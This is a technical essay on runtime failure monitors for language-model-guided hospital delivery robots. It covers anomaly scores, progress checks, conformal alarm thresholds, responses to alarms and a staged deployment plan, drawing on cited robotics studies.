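Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) tested scores of this kind in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, using simulated driving scenes, some with traps such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. They set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes stayed below it. With stored pictures from the same routes, the monitor flagged 86% of the trap scenes and 5% of the normal ones. After they removed those pictures, as if the car were on new roads, it flagged 99% of the trap scenes but also 57% of the normal ones. A delivery robot with such a monitor would probably raise alarms all over a new ward, most of them false.

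Comparing lists of objects instead of raw pictures made the monitor less sensitive to appearance. With a 7-billion-parameter language model computing the embeddings, the false-alarm rate on new routes was 19%, but this version received perfect object lists. When the lists came from an actual object detector, which had trouble with the simulator's graphics, accuracy on the familiar routes was only about 70%.

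Monitors that check the robot's camera images are good at detecting dark corridors, dirty lenses and unfamiliar rooms, but they can't detect a heavier load or a request that names the wrong ward.

Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, built the monitor into the navigation network, so that it reacts mainly to things that affect the commands. They retrained the network to summarise each picture as a set of bell curves, with a penalty for straying from a standard curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the size of that penalty:

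$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of curve $j$. Familiar pictures give low values because the network practised on them.

The team tested this on a four-legged Spot robot, with 20 trials for each fault. "Handled" means the robot recovered, or asked for help when it couldn't. In a comparison version, the robot picked its recovery moves at random instead of turning away from the part of the picture that had raised the score.

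| Fault | Detected | Handled | Average time from detection | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out cameras | 20 | 20 | 5.0 s | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 11.3 s | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way round | 20 | 15 | 7.3 s | 11 |
| Sudden obstacle close to the robot | 18 | 17 | 2.2 s | 11 |

These are some of the best figures from a physical robot, but 18 detections in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%. The team also chose the faults. The network follows paths without a language model, so the trials don't cover misread instructions. Recovering from a sudden obstacle took 2.2 seconds, so the robot would still need a fast local planner.

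### Disagreement and stated confidence

If a command generator returns a different waypoint each time it receives the same picture, it has probably not found a clear match for the instruction. Repeating the query is slow. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a paper on robot arms, used 32 samples per decision for its baseline methods and could run them only on recordings. A low temperature also hides variation between replies. At the temperature of 0.1 that Hafez and colleagues used, a wrong reply would be nearly as repeatable as a right one.

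Models that output several commands at once allow a check that takes less computation. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a robot-arm model that predicts 50 actions and carries out five before predicting again, so each new batch overlaps the previous one by 45 actions. A large difference between the overlapping predictions is a warning sign. The check works for ambiguous scenes, such as two similar doors, but not if the model mistakes a glass door for an open passage every time.

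Developers can also have the language model judge whether the robot is "confused", as *Fast-SmartWay* (2025) does. But one misreading of a picture can produce both a wrong command and a confident answer. Developers therefore need to test the model's stated confidence separately, on recorded runs in which people have marked each command as right or wrong. If the model gave 200 commands with a stated confidence of 90% and only 150 were right, a stated 90% corresponds to 75% accuracy in that building, and it may correspond to a different accuracy in another.

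A separate model used as a judge needs the same test. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), three general models assessed videos of a robot closing a box. GPT-4o was the most reliable, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro often confused closed lids with open ones. Their successors are probably better, but they would have to be tested to find out by how much.

Identifying the cause of a failure is even harder. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a monitor for a real robot correctly identified the type of failure in 54.3% of cases on familiar tasks and 21.7% on unfamiliar ones. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A robot in a new ward therefore shouldn't rely on such a diagnosis to choose its response.

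### Movement, progress and blocked commands

A robot can predict how far each command should move it and compare that with the distance it actually covers. Suppose a command should move it 50 cm, with a usual error of 3 cm (one standard deviation), and it moves 42 cm. The squared error in units of its usual size is

$$\left(\frac{50-42}{3}\right)^2 \approx 7.1 .$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, this number exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of checks. Repeated high values suggest a damp floor, a thick mat, a heavy load or a cable around a wheel. The robot has to measure the distance with its laser scanner or camera, because counting wheel rotations still gives the full 50 cm when the wheels slip on a wet floor. The same comparison can show that the robot has left the region its reachability safety layer predicted, so the layer no longer protects it.

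This check is especially useful for language-model systems. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports 31 exploratory runs with a four-legged Unitree Go2 and lists movements the agent never verified among the main sources of failure. The robot also failed both runs in which it had to count. Comparing distances wouldn't reveal a mistake such as miscounting doors, because the robot would still move exactly as commanded.

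A robot can detect some wrong turns from its lack of progress. *Talk2Escape* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules for this. The first raises an alarm when the robot has been within 0.5 m of its current position at least three times. The second raises an alarm when the robot's average distance from the goal over the last two steps is greater than over the two steps before. The second rule requires the goal's position, and it also raises an alarm on a correct route that first leads away from the goal, as many corridors do.

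After an alarm, the robot stops and asks for directions. In simulation, this raised one navigation system's success rate from 48.8% to 66.0%. (A results table gives 72.0%, but that is higher than the share of runs that came near the goal at any point, so two columns are probably swapped.) The answers included the exact direction and distance of the goal, so the gain mostly reflects the value of good directions and is little evidence of how well the alarm rules work.

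In *GroundControl*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined several measures of progress into one score and used it to rank 300 simulated runs. For GPT-4o, the ranking separated failures from successes almost perfectly, far better than rankings based on how varied the model's actions were or how often its plans changed. But the team computed the score after each run ended, partly from how much closer to the goal the robot got. A run counted as a success if the robot came within 1 m of the goal, so the score included nearly the same information that defined success. The experiment doesn't show how early a robot could detect that it was failing.

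The share of commands that the safety layer changes or blocks can help reveal unfamiliar conditions, and the robot already logs it. If the share is normally 2% and rises to 15%, the model is probably misjudging gaps, or the corridor is unusually crowded. The safety layer does not react to a glass door that the sensors miss. It also does not react when a laser scanner has stopped returning readings, so a sudden fall to zero should also trigger an alarm.

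### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from familiar runs and limits the false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. With a target of 5%, it works like this:

1. Make 99 successful deliveries under familiar conditions.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these 99 peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Use as the threshold the peak in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\alpha$ the target.

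One more familiar run brings the total to 100. Its peak exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5% if every rank is equally likely.

The peaks matter because one run gives the monitor many chances to raise an alarm. With 120 independent checks per run and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, 99.8% of ordinary runs would have at least one false alarm. Some monitors for robot arms, such as *FailureSpot*, change the threshold during a run. *VLA-FAIL* keeps the threshold constant because its runs vary a lot in length, as deliveries do. Longer runs tend to have higher peaks, so the 99 runs should include the long routes.

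The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs a team might have collected. With any one set, the actual rate will usually be between 2% and 10%. Each additional monitor adds its own false alarms. If five monitors each have a target of 1%, their combined rate stays within 5%. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99, each monitor's threshold is the highest of its 99 peaks.

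The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that drew its scores at random would meet it and still miss 95% of the dangerous runs. The hospital can find the detection rate only by staging unfamiliar conditions, such as a covered lens, a damp floor or a request for a ward that has moved. Measuring the delay as well requires marking when each failure began. *FailureSpot* did this frame by frame, looking for the first clear departure from the task.

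The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores from the 99 runs and the new one is equally likely. In effect, the new run must take place under the same conditions as the others. A different ward, a new cleaning product on the floor or a move from day to night work breaks this requirement. False alarms can then become much more common, as in the driving scenes, where the rate rose from 5% to 57%. A shift can also lower the scores, so that the monitor fails to raise an alarm when it should.

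Exchangeability can fail even when the robot stays in the same building. Wang, Loo and Hsu cut their recordings into segments and argue that the segments' scores are exchangeable because each score uses only its own segment. But neighbouring segments are correlated, as are runs at one site, so 99 segments from three drives are much less informative than 99 separate drives. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating a monitor on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust to shift, which could help with the changes developers anticipate.

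### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on what still works. For the linen robot in the invented hospital example, the rules might be:

| Alarm | First response | If the alarm continues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures, sensors working | Halve the speed | The conventional planner drives to the nearest waiting place |
| Dark cameras or missing laser readings | Stop, with a light and a sound | Staff move the robot by hand |
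| Movement differs from the command | Slow down gently, since hard braking can cause a slide | Stop clear of the route and have someone check the floor and wheels |
| Loops or no progress | Stop at the side and look around | Ask a person |
| Many blocked commands | Halve the speed | The planner picks another route |

Slowing down is the least disruptive response and gives other components time to work. Sinha and colleagues used that time to have a language model assess whether the anomaly was dangerous. On a real quadrotor drone, the fast monitor took about 0.05 seconds per picture, and the language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 3.1 seconds on average. During the wait, the drone's planner kept two safe alternatives within reach. In 500 simulated scenarios, drones that used this method always reached the alternative the language model selected, compared with 15% for drones that planned an escape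 only once they needed one. A ground robot at 0.5 m/s would travel about 1.6 m in those 3.1 seconds, so it too should slow down before it passes the last place where it could pull over.

Stopping on the spot is often a bad choice in a hospital. In a 90 cm gap between beds, a robot 50 cm wide leaves 40 cm, which is too little for a wheelchair or an emergency team with a trolley. A stopped robot can also hold a fire door open or keep lift doors from closing. The hospital can mark waiting places on the map, for example every 15 m, and let the robot stop elsewhere only if its sensors have failed or someone is in its path. Staff then need a way to release the wheels and push it aside. Reversing can also be unsafe. *InFeR*'s robot backs out of trouble by replaying its past commands in reverse, but in a ward someone may have stepped behind it.

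Conventional planners can take over when the language model is the weak part. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) uses large models to choose fallback goals in advance, so an ordinary motion planner can act as soon as a monitor raises an alarm. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a related design that passes control to a safety controller when a short-range reachability calculation predicts danger. Neither arrangement helps if the planner depends on the same broken laser scanner. A planner that doesn't know what the nurse wanted can take the robot to a waiting place but can't complete the delivery.

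*LG-VLN* (2026) lets the robot try to recover by itself. It first looks around, then discards what it has recorded about the target and identifies the target again from new pictures. If repeated attempts fail, the software ends the run. In a hospital, the robot should call someone at that point.

*AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such calls for help in simulation. A separate 4-billion-parameter model checks the last few pictures against the instruction while the robot keeps driving. If it outputs "lost", the robot halts, and a remote person clicks on a point in the camera picture or specifies a turn. On the unseen houses of R2R-CE, this raised DualVLN's success rate from 64.3% to 75.5%. InternVLA-N1's success rate rose from 55.4% to 69.9%, but its SPL fell from 52.1% to 28.7%, so the rescued runs probably involved long detours. These success rates include human help, and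 under the test plan's rules each rescued run would count as an intervention.

Helpers also have limited time. If 20 robots each make 20 deliveries a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means 20 false alarms a day. If each one reaches a nurse, the nurses will soon start to ignore them.

### Releasing the robot in stages

The staged release from the test plan can also supply the familiar runs that the thresholds need. For the linen robot, the stages could be:

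| Stage | Where, when and how | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One corridor, weekdays from 10 to 4, half speed, with an attendant | No contact with a person, and at most two failures in 61 deliveries |
| 2 | Same corridor, day and night, full speed, with an attendant | 99 successful deliveries for the thresholds, and at least 18 of 20 staged faults detected |
| 3 | Same corridor, quiet hours, half speed, alone, with help two minutes away | At most ten alarms in 100 deliveries, and no serious failure without an alarm |
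| 4 | Same corridor, all hours, full speed, alone | Another corridor may start at stage 1 |

The robot goes back to stage 1 after any contact with a person, and back one stage after more than ten alarms in 100 deliveries. If conditions hadn't changed, thresholds set from 99 runs would produce that many alarms only about one time in 20, so a change in conditions is the more likely explanation. The thresholds from stage 2 may not suit stage 3, because the robot drives more slowly and people behave differently when it has no attendant. The hospital should compare the new peaks with the old ones during the first week.

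The logs should keep the pictures, commands, scores and response for the 30 seconds before each alarm, along with a person's verdict on whether the alarm was justified. Patients will appear in these pictures, so the hospital needs a rule for who may view them and when to delete them.

Failures that raise no alarm are more valuable and harder to find. A robot may deliver linen to the wrong ward without producing an unusual score. Staff complaints will reveal some of these failures, and a weekly check of 20 randomly chosen runs without alarms will reveal others. Each failure found this way becomes a new test case.

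Developers will also want to train the model on the corrections. Liu and colleagues did this by pairing each wrong output with a helper's correction. With a helper still available, success rose from 75.5% to 76.2%. A hospital would have to weigh that small gain against repeating the full set of tests on the retrained model.
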